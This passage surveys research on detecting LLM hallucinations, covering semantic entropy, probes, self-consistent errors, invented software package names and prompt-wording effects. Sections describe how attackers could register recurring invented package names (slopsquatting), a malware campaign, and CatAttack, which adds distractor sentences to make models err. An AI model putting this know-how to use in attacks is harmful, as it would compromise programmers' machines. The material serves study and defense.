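Semantic entropy can also be high when the answers are correct. One cause is faulty grouping. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", and proposes recording which answers imply which others instead of only checking whether they are equivalent.

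For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule that groups two answers if at least one entails the other and they don't contradict each other. This would put the date and the year in one group. But looser grouping can hide real disagreement. OATML found a case where even the ordinary procedure grouped "brain", the right answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, with "central nervous system", a wrong one. OATML recommends checking some groupings by hand before using the method in a product.

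Long answers make the grouping harder. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to SQuAD questions, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of the answers and the number of groups. If each of a question's ten long answers is in its own group, the discrete entropy is 2.30, so it can't rank questions where this happens against each other. The paper replaces the groups with a measure of how similar each pair of answers is.

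A question with several correct answers can also cause high entropy. Suppose ten replies to "Name an animal that lives in the desert" split 3, 3, 2 and 2 between camels, scorpions, rattlesnakes and fennec foxes. The entropy is 1.37 nats, higher than for the groups of 5, 3 and 2, even though every reply is correct.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect with 539 questions, each in three versions. One version had a single correct answer, one accepted any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one omitted so much context that the right response was to ask what the user meant. The researchers ran 16 detection methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. For each method, they discarded the most suspect answers and measured how much accuracy improved among the rest. A score of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 is as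 good as knowing which answers are wrong.

| Questions | Score of semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| One correct answer | 0.589 |
| Several correct answers | 0.429 |
| One correct answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.444 |
| All three versions together | 0.425 |

All 16 methods got worse, but semantic entropy held up better than most. The score for asking the model to state its confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262 on questions with several correct answers.

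Measured uncertainty was higher for questions with several correct answers, which causes false alarms, and tended to be lower for ambiguous questions. A model can settle on one reading of an unclear question and answer it the same way each time, so the detector misses a case where the model should have asked for clarification. This also makes it hard to correct for ambiguity by moving the alarm threshold. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that a separate signal of whether a question is ambiguous helps to predict errors from uncertainty. However, the models that supply this signal must be trained on questions that people have labeled as ambiguous or clear.

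### Predicting the entropy from one answer

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, and considers around five samples enough for most purposes. Part of that computing goes to grouping the answers by meaning. For ten answers, the program compares nine pairs if they all mean the same thing and 45 if they all differ. Each pair can require two judgments, one in each direction.

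Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid the extra samples by reading the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. For each training question, they record the hidden state for one greedy answer, draw ten more answers at temperature 1, compute the discrete semantic entropy, and label the question "high" or "low". They then train a linear classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the hidden state. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer to a new question, and a version that reads the hidden state at the last token of the question needs no answer.

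The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Some of the highest values came from BioASQ, where a probe could score well partly by detecting yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers. Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes track the model's uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no questions with such passages.

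The semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on right and wrong answers when the questions resembled the training set. On new kinds of question, the semantic entropy probes did better by 2.2 to 10.5 AUROC points (out of 100), depending on the model. They did not perform as well as full sampling. They also require access to hidden states, which customers of commercial services usually don't have. And because they are trained to predict semantic entropy, they share its inability to detect errors that the model repeats consistently. If the model gets a question wrong in the same way ten times, that question is labelled "low" in the training data.

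### Correcting for small samples

With ten samples, rarer answers often don't appear at all. An answer with a probability of 5% is missing from ten samples 60% of the time, so the discrete formula tends to underestimate the entropy. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If f₁ of the groups contain only one answer, the Good–Turing estimate of the share of the distribution that the sample covers is

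Ĉ = 1 − f₁/n

where n is the number of samples. Dividing the number of groups by Ĉ gives an estimate of how many meanings exist in total. For the source paper, three of the four groups contain one answer, so Ĉ is 0.7 and the estimated number of meanings is 4/0.7, or about 5.7. An established correction, the Chao–Shen estimator, uses Ĉ to adjust the entropy:

H = −Σᵢ Ĉpᵢ ln(Ĉpᵢ) / (1 − (1 − Ĉpᵢ)ⁿ)

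where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. This raises the entropy for the source paper from 0.94 to 1.43.

McCabe and colleagues combined the Good–Turing estimate with another that uses the entailment scores between answers. They tested the combined estimator on five models and four sets of questions, using the entropy calculated from 100 samples and their token probabilities as the true value. With ten samples, it had the smallest average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ, for example, its error was 0.69 to 0.83, compared with 1.64 to 2.04 for plain counting. The estimated number of meanings alone detected wrong answers as well as or better than most of the more complicated methods they tried.

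None of this helps when all ten answers agree. Then f₁ is 0, Ĉ is 1, and the Chao–Shen entropy is still 0.

### Choosing how many samples to draw

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, vary the number of samples from question to question. Their program keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy, updates it after each sample, and stops when its variance falls below a chosen threshold. It also uses the fact that a meaning's probability is at least the total probability of the different wordings of it seen so far. If the first answer has a probability of 95%, all other meanings together have at most 5%, so even one sample gives some information about the entropy.

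This method needed 59% as many samples as the estimators in the *Nature* paper to reach the same AUROC. The gain was largest when samples were few. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, it raised AUROC from 0.670 for plain counting to 0.737 with two samples per question, and from 0.734 to 0.763 with five. For the newer Mistral-Small-24B, the gain on the same questions with five samples was negligible (0.688 to 0.691). The method also needs training questions to learn how many meanings to expect, and Ciosek and colleagues used 200 for each combination of model and dataset.

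*Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to search for different answers. Its program finds an important word in an answer, replaces it with another likely one and lets the model continue from there. It gives the new answer less weight if the replacement was improbable, so that rare meanings don't count too much. Averaged over three models and four datasets, the method raised AUROC from ordinary semantic entropy's 0.70 to 0.80 with two samples, and from 0.80 to 0.86 with five.

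These figures are not comparable with those in the *Nature* paper, because Sun and colleagues labeled a question as a hallucination if any of three sampled answers was wrong. If 30% of a model's sampled answers to a question are wrong, at least one of three will be wrong 66% of the time, although a single low-temperature answer would probably be right. This labeling puts more questions with varied answers in the "wrong" class, which favors any detector that relies on variation.

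If the model repeats an error, adaptive sampling also spends the least effort on an answer that needs more scrutiny. Confident, matching answers reduce the variance quickly, so the program stops after one or two samples and reports low entropy.

This limits the method most on models whose answers vary little. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) examined models trained to follow human preferences and found that, under one way of grouping answers, all samples had the same meaning on 79% of questions. These questions all have an entropy of 0, so semantic entropy does no better than chance at telling which of them got made-up answers. The uncertainty in the model's individual token choices did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.603. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) proposes retraining the model so that its answers vary more.

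## Wrong answers that return in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors in nine language models and tested several kinds of detector on such errors, including some that don't compare samples.

### Counting self-consistent errors

For each question, Tan and colleagues took the model's greedy answer. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and compared all 16 by meaning, with the same two-way entailment test that semantic entropy uses. The error counts as self-consistent if

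r₁ ≡ r₂ ≡ … ≡ r₁₅ ≡ g

where g is the greedy answer, r₁ to r₁₅ are the samples, and ≡ means "has the same meaning as". If even one answer differs, the error counts as inconsistent. A separate model, Llama-3.1-70B, graded the answers against a reference, and a check by hand disagreed with it on 1 of 300.

The nine models were five from the Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four from the Llama 3 family, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ, a set of science questions, and TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. (Studies of longer tasks disagree about how size affects the two.)

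Repeated errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. In an invented example, a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. A detector that caught every inconsistent error but no repeated ones would find 75% of the small model's errors and 50% of the larger model's.

The models may fail on different questions even though their totals are about the same. A larger model may correctly answer some questions that a smaller model gets wrong in every sample, but repeat a single wrong answer to other questions, where the smaller model's answers would have varied.

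### What fifteen matching samples show

If a model gives one wrong answer in a share p of its samples, the chance that all 15 samples match is p¹⁵.

| Share of samples with the same wrong answer | Chance that all 15 match |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 21% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 99% | 86% |

An error that returns 95% of the time is therefore more likely to be classed as inconsistent than as self-consistent. An error that appears in all 15 samples is compatible with any rate of return from 78% to 100% (the 95% interval).

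Temperature also affects whether an error passes the 15-sample test. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares each token's probability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If an answer depends on a single token, with an 80% chance of the wrong one and a 20% chance of the right one at temperature 1, the chance of the wrong token at 0.5 is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. The error then passes the test about 40% of the time instead of 3.5%. The label "self-consistent" therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and temperature.

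Faulty grouping has the opposite effect. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, and one wrong entailment judgment, such as the earlier failure to match a full date with its year, is enough to move a repeated error into the inconsistent group. Some errors in that group therefore hardly vary, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than fixed and varying errors really are.

### How the detectors did

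Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model and source of questions, one where all the wrong answers were self-consistent and one where they were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so that trained detectors had equal amounts to learn from.

Tan and colleagues tried four detectors. Token probability is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. P(True) is the probability that the model says yes when asked whether its answer is true. For semantic entropy, they drew ten samples, also at a temperature of 0.5. The probe was a small neural network they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden state at the last token. The table gives the AUROC of each detector for Llama-3.1-8B.

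| Detector | SciQ, inconsistent | SciQ, self-consistent | TriviaQA, inconsistent | TriviaQA, self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

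Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.46 almost entirely because of how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. They picked wrong answers for which all 15 samples had the same meaning, then computed the entropy of ten samples at the same temperature, so nearly all of those answers should score about 0. No right answer can score lower than 0, and a tie counts as half. If every wrong answer scores exactly 0, the AUROC is therefore t/2, where t is the share of right answers that also score 0, and it can't exceed 0.5. A value of 0.46 is what one would expect if 92% of the right answers were unanimous too.

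Semantic entropy scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors across four models and both question sets. Scores can be slightly above 0.5 because ten samples can include a stray answer that the 15 samples did not.

The other rows are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that those detectors will fail. (Token probability comes closest, since an answer that returns every time must have a high total probability, though each wording of it may not.) P(True) and the probes don't measure agreement, yet they also did worse on self-consistent errors in every comparison. These errors are harder to tell from right answers even inside the model. The probes still did much better than guessing, scoring 0.75 to 0.86 when trained on the same question set, so the hidden states contain some sign of the error.

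### Adding a probe on a second model

Tan and colleagues noticed that models often don't share their repeated errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained another probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is

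s = (1 − λ)·s₁ + λ·s₂

where s₁ comes from the probe on the original model, s₂ comes from the probe on the verifier, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that they chose on separate validation questions.

This raised the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. Across all four models and both question sets, the AUROC for self-consistent errors rose by 1.5 to 8.2 points (out of 100) when the probes were trained on the same question set they were tested on, and by 5.0 to 10.0 points when they were trained on the other one.

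Part of the gain probably comes from using a more capable verifier. On SciQ, the probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states scored 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 by itself, and adding the original model's probe raised that only to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight was λ = 1, which ignores the original model. But size can't explain the whole gain. A probe on the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 scored only 0.813 by itself, yet combining it with the original model's probe gave 0.845, compared with 0.836 for an equally small Qwen verifier. A model from another family seems to supply information that the original lacks.

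The 9.6% describes one pair of models, the second five times the size of the first. The other 90.4% includes questions that Llama got right, but also questions on which its answers varied between samples or it made a different mistake, so Llama would not necessarily correct nine in ten of Qwen's repeated errors.

Once trained, the method takes fairly little compute to run. The verifier processes each answer once, whereas methods that compare samples from two models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question. The method does require graded answers for training. The verifier's probe needs only the text of the question and answer, so a customer could in principle use it to check a commercial model whose hidden states are unavailable.

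### Confident errors about things a model knows

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it learned something false, but it can also be confidently wrong about a fact that it gets right elsewhere. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". To find them, they

1. kept questions that the model answered correctly in one greedy answer and in five samples at a temperature of 0.5,
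2. put an irrelevant preamble in front of those questions and kept the ones that the model now got wrong at temperature zero, and
3. measured how certain the model was of the wrong answer.

In one preamble, a child asked for help with a school project. The other contained deliberate spelling mistakes and described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that made the fewest mistakes in separating right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty above the threshold, so a user who rejected only uncertain answers would have accepted them. Of the rejection methods they tested, one that measured the variety among samples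 let the most errors through.

The label "certain" can overstate how consistently an error recurs. For one version of Mistral-7B, the threshold was a first-token probability of 0.5, and an answer that starts the same way only half the time is a random error. The label fits the instruction-tuned version better, since about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. Even at exactly 0.9, however, there is about a four-in-five chance that at least one of 15 samples at temperature 1 would start differently.

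Some questions are more prone to confident errors than chance would explain. Simhi and colleagues took all the questions that caused a confident error under either preamble and calculated the share that did so under both. When they measured confidence by first-token probability, the share was 18% to 36%, depending on the model and questions, compared with 3% to 13% for equally large random selections of errors. Most of the questions still caused a confident error under only one preamble.

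Repeating the full prompt would often fail to reveal these mistakes. Asking the plain question would expose them, because Simhi and colleagues chose questions that the model answers correctly when asked plainly. But a user doesn't know in advance which part of a prompt to remove.

Both studies used models from 2024. Simhi and colleagues found that larger models were no safer in their test. Gemma-2-27B was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so. Althoubi found that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers coincide more often. This suggests that newer models may also repeat their errors, but Althoubi used a different measure and tested models on mathematics problems.

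### Software packages that don't exist

Repeated errors can do harm even when someone would notice them quickly. In the best-studied example, language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Packages are bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript), where anyone with an email address can publish one.

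Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, tested 16 models, three commercial GPT models and the rest open. For each programming language, they used about 19,200 prompts, half taken from questions on the forum Stack Overflow and half written by a language model from the descriptions of popular packages. This produced 576,000 code samples. They collected package names from the installation commands in the code, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the package registries' lists of January 10, 2024.

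Of 2.23 million package names generated by language models, 19.7% were invented, including 205,474 distinct names. The share of invented names averaged 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

To see whether the inventions were random, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name, ran each one ten more times, and counted how often the same name came back. (They report the first and last rows of the table, and that 58% came back more than once. The other two rows follow by subtraction.)

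| Times the name came back in ten repeats | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| Ten | 43% |
| Two to nine | 15% |
| One | 3% |
| None | 39% |

So most invented names either returned every time or never returned. If each had roughly the same moderate chance of appearing, most would have returned only some of the time.

A prompt may have a high error rate even if the original invented name never came back, because the test counted only repeats of that name and not other invented names.

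The way the prompts were chosen for the test favors recurring names. Suppose 100 prompts each produce a particular invented name every time, and 1,000 others each do so 10% of the time. One sample from each prompt will produce about 100 names of each kind, so about half of the observed names will be fully reproducible, although only one prompt in eleven produces its name every time. The 43% therefore describes the invented names a person is likely to come across, not all the names a model might invent.

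Temperature may also have raised the figure. In the main experiment, the models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but answered the questions about packages at 0.01, which is close to greedy decoding. If the repeats used the same settings, the models would have received the same question about the original task each time and answered it with almost no randomness, so the names they invented would nearly always return. The question about the code would have changed whenever the code did. This could explain some of the split between names that always returned and names that never did.

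An invented package name is often the continuation that the model rates most likely, and random sampling is not the main cause. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers eight models, reports that an average of 24.7% of packages were invented under ordinary sampling and 19.3% under greedy decoding. When Spracklen and colleagues stopped their models from choosing unlikely tokens, the share of invented names rose slightly.

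Asking the model a different question works better for catching these errors than repeating the original one. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models correctly judged names from their own output more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, tended to call every name valid.

Newer models invent fewer package names than the open models of 2024 did. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look lower.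 Churilov drew only one sample per prompt, so the results don't show whether newer models still repeat an invented name when given the same prompt again.

It does show that names recur across prompts. All five models invented the same 104 names, which appeared 2,699 times in about 200,000 answers, an average of about 26 times each.

### Why recurrence helps an attacker

An attacker who knows that a model will recommend a certain nonexistent package can publish malicious code under that name. Installing a package can run its code immediately, so a programmer who follows the model's advice may not get a chance to inspect the code first. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* credits the term to Seth Larson.

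The attack depends on the same name appearing twice, first for the attacker and then for the victim. If a name appears in a share r of the answers to a prompt, an attacker who draws one sample finds it with probability r. If N programmers later send the same prompt, about N·r of them will see it. The expected number of programmers reached per attacker's sample is therefore

N · r²

Suppose 1,000 programmers ask the model and an attacker samples one answer. If a name appears in every answer, the attacker finds it and reaches all 1,000 programmers. If it appears in 1% of answers, the attacker has a 1% chance of finding it and would then reach about 10 programmers, so the expected number reached is 0.1. An attacker can find rarer names by drawing more samples, but each name still reaches few people.

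Real programmers phrase their requests differently, so the most useful names for an attacker are those that return under many prompts. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers could monitor the output of popular models and register the names that appear most often. The search is inexpensive. Churilov estimates that the five-model experiment cost about $1,160 in model fees.

Attackers can't easily guess the names without asking a model. In Spracklen and colleagues' data, only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two character edits of a real package, and 48.6% were at least six edits away. Churilov's 104 shared names are easier to guess because 54 of them are one edit away from a real package.

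Because the names recur, defenders can also find them with only a few samples. Churilov sent an early version of the shared list to PyPI's security team, which reported that its rules already blocked many of the names but left 41 open to registration.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Showing that attackers have used the method is harder than showing that they could. In October 2025, Koi Security reported a campaign it named PhantomRaven, which consisted of 126 malicious npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads. Each package held only a harmless script but listed a dependency at an outside web address. During installation, npm fetched and ran that dependency, which sent the user's email addresses and details of the computer to a server.

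Koi Security says the campaign's author chose names that language models invent, such as "unused-imports" in place of the real "eslint-plugin-unused-imports". The evidence for this is weak. Many of the names are real ones with the prefix removed, which a person could think of without a model, and programmers might leave off the prefix by mistake. Koi Security also says that people installed the packages because AI recommended them, but it doesn't show any model doing so.

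The motive is also in dispute. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) reports 88 more packages from the same source, published between November 2025 and February 2026. The packages' author then told Endor Labs, where Misal and Raj work, that the aim was to show organizations that they were vulnerable. Misal and Raj objected to the secrecy and to the amount of data the packages collected, but found no sign that the code had taken passwords or other credentials. Koi Security, however, had described the theft of access tokens.

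Churilov's registry checks are better evidence because they start from names that models invented. Of 2,282 such names, 25 (about 1%) had become real packages within roughly six months. One of them carried malware, which npm removed. Most of the others have not been examined, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to reserve the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the experiment. None of this shows that the people behind the malware got the names from a language model.

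The shared names were also public by mistake for six months, which let Churilov compare them with unpublished names. Publication had no visible effect on whether a name was registered as a package. One of the 104 published names was registered, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. With so few registrations, only a large effect would have been visible.

An invented name can also recur because someone saved it in a file. Every agent that reads the file then gets the name, however rarely the model would produce it again. The security company Aikido describes "react-codeshift", an npm package that didn't exist but appeared in a set of instructions for coding agents, which are AI programs that carry out programming tasks. Aikido guesses that a model wrote the instructions and that nobody tested them. Other programmers copied the files, and the name spread to 237 code repositories. A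 researcher registered the name before any attacker did, and the package still received a couple of downloads a day, which Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions.

### Defenses against invented packages

Looking up each name in the registry before installing it catches only names that nobody has registered, and those are harmless because the installation would fail anyway. Once an attacker publishes a package under one of these names, the lookup succeeds. For this reason, Spracklen and colleagues consider a plain registry check ineffective. They think a list of known good packages would work better, though somebody would have to keep it up to date.

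Aikido advises checking who published a package as well as its name. The publication date can help too. Churilov used it to separate packages that already existed when a model named them from those created afterwards. A programmer could similarly suspect any package newer than the model's training data, since the model can't have learned about it in training. This test would raise false alarms when a model finds a real new package by searching the web.

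*PackMonitor* checks package names earlier, while the model is writing them, and aims to eliminate invented ones. If the list of permitted names comes from an open registry, an attacker can still add to it by registering a name.

Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to make two open models invent fewer package names. For retrieval, they added five statements to each prompt, describing real packages that suit similar tasks. For self-refinement, they asked the model whether its suggestions were valid and, if it answered no, had it try again, up to five times. For fine-tuning, they retrained the model on earlier answers without the invented names.

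| Defense | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, invented names | CodeLlama 7B, invented names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-refinement | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-refinement did little to reduce errors in CodeLlama, which classified nearly every package as valid. Fine-tuning reduced the errors most but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, a standard coding test, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

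Training also has to rely on a record of which packages are real. Churilov notes that a more recent method by Spracklen and others trains a model to stop producing invented package names, using the registry to label each name as valid or invented. If an attacker registered an invented name before training started, the method would label that name valid.

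## Errors that depend on the wording of the prompt

Some errors appear in every sample from one prompt but disappear when someone rewords it, so a tester has to vary the wording to find them. The confident errors that Simhi and colleagues produced with irrelevant preambles are one example.

### Ten repeats and ten paraphrases

Suppose the historian in the earlier example was really born in 1904. A user asks for the birth year ten times in the same words, then once in each of ten other wordings.

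| Test | Answers | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Ten repeats of one wording | 1912 ten times | 0 |
| Ten wordings, one answer each | 1904 six times, 1912 four times | 0.67 |

The paraphrases, unlike the repeats, give a reason to doubt the answer, although they don't show which year is right. If wording made no difference, the chance that all six answers of 1904 would fall among the paraphrases is C(10, 6)/C(20, 6), or about 0.5%, so the split is unlikely to be luck.

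Without the repeats, the second row would be ambiguous. Perhaps six of the wordings always produce 1904 and four always produce 1912, or perhaps every wording produces 1904 in 60% of samples. To tell these apart, the user can draw several answers from each wording, the same number each time, and split the entropy into two parts:

H(all answers) = average H(answers to one wording) + the part due to wording

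If each wording has its own fixed answer, the average is 0 and wording accounts for all of the 0.67. If every wording produces the same mixture of answers, the average is 0.67 and wording accounts for none of it.

### Irrelevant text

Adding irrelevant text to a question can change a model's answer. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) reports an early case in a model that answered questions by choosing operations such as "next" and "min". Four meaningless phrases, built from words that the model had linked to the wrong operations, together cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Phrases built from words with little influence on the model cut it only to 27.1%.

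Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would make newer models fail on any mathematics problem. In their method, CatAttack, one language model keeps rewriting a problem until a second, inexpensive model gets it wrong. They then tried the successful rewrites on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and picked out three sentences to add to other problems: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question about whether the answer could be around 175. When the remark about cats was added, a model's answer to a coin-tossing problem changed from the correct 7/128 to 7/32.

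The paper tested the sentences on 225 problems, asking each problem several times with and without them. The table lists the sentences in the paper's numbered order and shows how many times higher the error rate was with each one than without it.

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on saving | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Remark about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
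| "Around 175" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

Rajeev and colleagues emphasize the last row, where R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. But that row counts a problem as failed if any of the three added sentences produced an error, so the model had three chances to fail. Even with no added sentence, a model that errs on 1.5% of single tries would fail at least once in three independent tries 4.4% of the time. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 8.2%, and the reported figure is 8.0%. Errors tend to recur on the same problems, so the true figures for three tries without an added sentence would be somewhat lower. The rows for single sentences are a fairer test, and they show a modest effect or none. They also rest on few errors, since 1.5% of 225 problems is between three and four.

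A change of wording can also correct an error. In one of the paper's examples, Jim and Bob weigh 200 pounds together, and Bob's weight minus three times Jim's is a quarter of Bob's. Adding "around 175" to the prompt changed the answer for Bob's weight from 171.43 to the correct 160.

In Akimitsu's experiment, an irrelevant passage made models less accurate but hardly less consistent. This is stronger evidence than CatAttack's that irrelevant text causes errors that repeat. CatAttack's more reliable finding may be that the added sentences made R1's response more than twice as long in 16.2% of cases.

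### Sentence patterns in place of meaning

A model can also respond to a question's grammatical pattern and partly ignore its words. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

To see how this arises, Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. For instance, a country always appeared in sentences such as "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". The sentences were deliberately vague, so that only the pattern indicated which kind of fact was meant. They then tested the models on facts in their usual pattern and in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact. The results below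 are for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Wording | Accuracy, usual pattern | Accuracy, another fact's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |

Moving a fact into another pattern cut accuracy by more than half. Reversing the meaning with antonyms hardly changed accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same. Random words did affect it, so the nonsense question about Paris is an extreme case that this experiment seldom reproduced. The researchers created the link between pattern and fact themselves, so the experiment shows that models can learn such links, but not how many they learn in ordinary training.

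Shaib and colleagues tested existing models on judging whether a text is positive or negative. They separated the instructions that had led a model to the right answer from those that had not, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms while keeping the sentence pattern. GPT-4o was right 69% of the time with reworded versions of instructions that had worked, and 36% of the time with reworded versions of instructions that had failed. OLMo-2-7B scored 85% and 48%, and Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% on both.

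Sorting the instructions by success makes some gap likely whatever the cause, so the gap is weak evidence that the sentence pattern is responsible. The result does show that an error tied to one wording often persists when words are replaced with synonyms. A tester who only swaps single words will therefore miss errors that changing the sentence structure might reveal. OLMo-2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on that data, and the study did not include reasoning models. Shaib and colleagues also found that unfamiliar sentence patterns can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

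### Entropy over paraphrases

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, built paraphrasing into semantic entropy. Their program

1. has a language model write paraphrases of the question,
2. discards those that are too far from the original in meaning or almost identical to it, and keeps three,
3. draws eight answers to each at a temperature of 0.8, and
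4. groups all 24 answers by meaning and computes the entropy from the share of answers in each group.

The new grouping procedure first merges identical answers, then very similar ones, then those that entail each other, and finally rechecks the borderline cases. The table gives AUROC for two models that answered 500 questions from each dataset without a supporting passage.

| Method | SQuAD, Llama3-8B | SQuAD, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B |
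|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary semantic entropy | 0.766 | 0.669 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| Paraphrases only | 0.751 | 0.633 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| New grouping only | 0.800 | 0.701 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| Both | 0.806 | 0.754 | 0.871 | 0.887 |

Paraphrasing alone had little effect and sometimes made results worse. Combined with the new grouping, it added about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B but almost nothing for Llama3-8B. When the models did have a passage containing the answer, adding paraphrases to the new grouping improved neither model's results.

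One possible reason is that different wordings of a question produce answers of different lengths and styles, which the ordinary grouping wrongly separates. Another is that these question sets may contain few errors that depend on wording, and the AUROC doesn't separate these from other errors. Because the method pools all 24 answers, a high score doesn't show whether the answers vary between wordings or within each one.

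A paraphrase can also change the question by accident. Rajeev and colleagues checked by hand the 114 rewritten problems that DeepSeek R1 had apparently failed, and only 60% still meant the same as the original. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, so fewer than half of the apparent failures were errors caused by wording. This sample is unfavorable because the program kept rewrites that a model had failed on, but it shows why somebody should read the paraphrases before trusting an alarm.

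### Questions whose answers must fit together

Other tests change the content of a question with a known effect on the answer. In one of the CatAttack problems, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, pays $1,500 a month in expenses and recovers the initial cost in ten months. Her monthly revenue is 25,000/10 + 1,500, or $4,000. A program can replace the name and the numbers and compute each new answer from the same formula. With $30,000, $1,800 and twelve months, the answer is $4,300. A model that has memorized the original problem, or that can do the arithmetic only with convenient numbers, will fail on some versions even if it always answers the original correctly.

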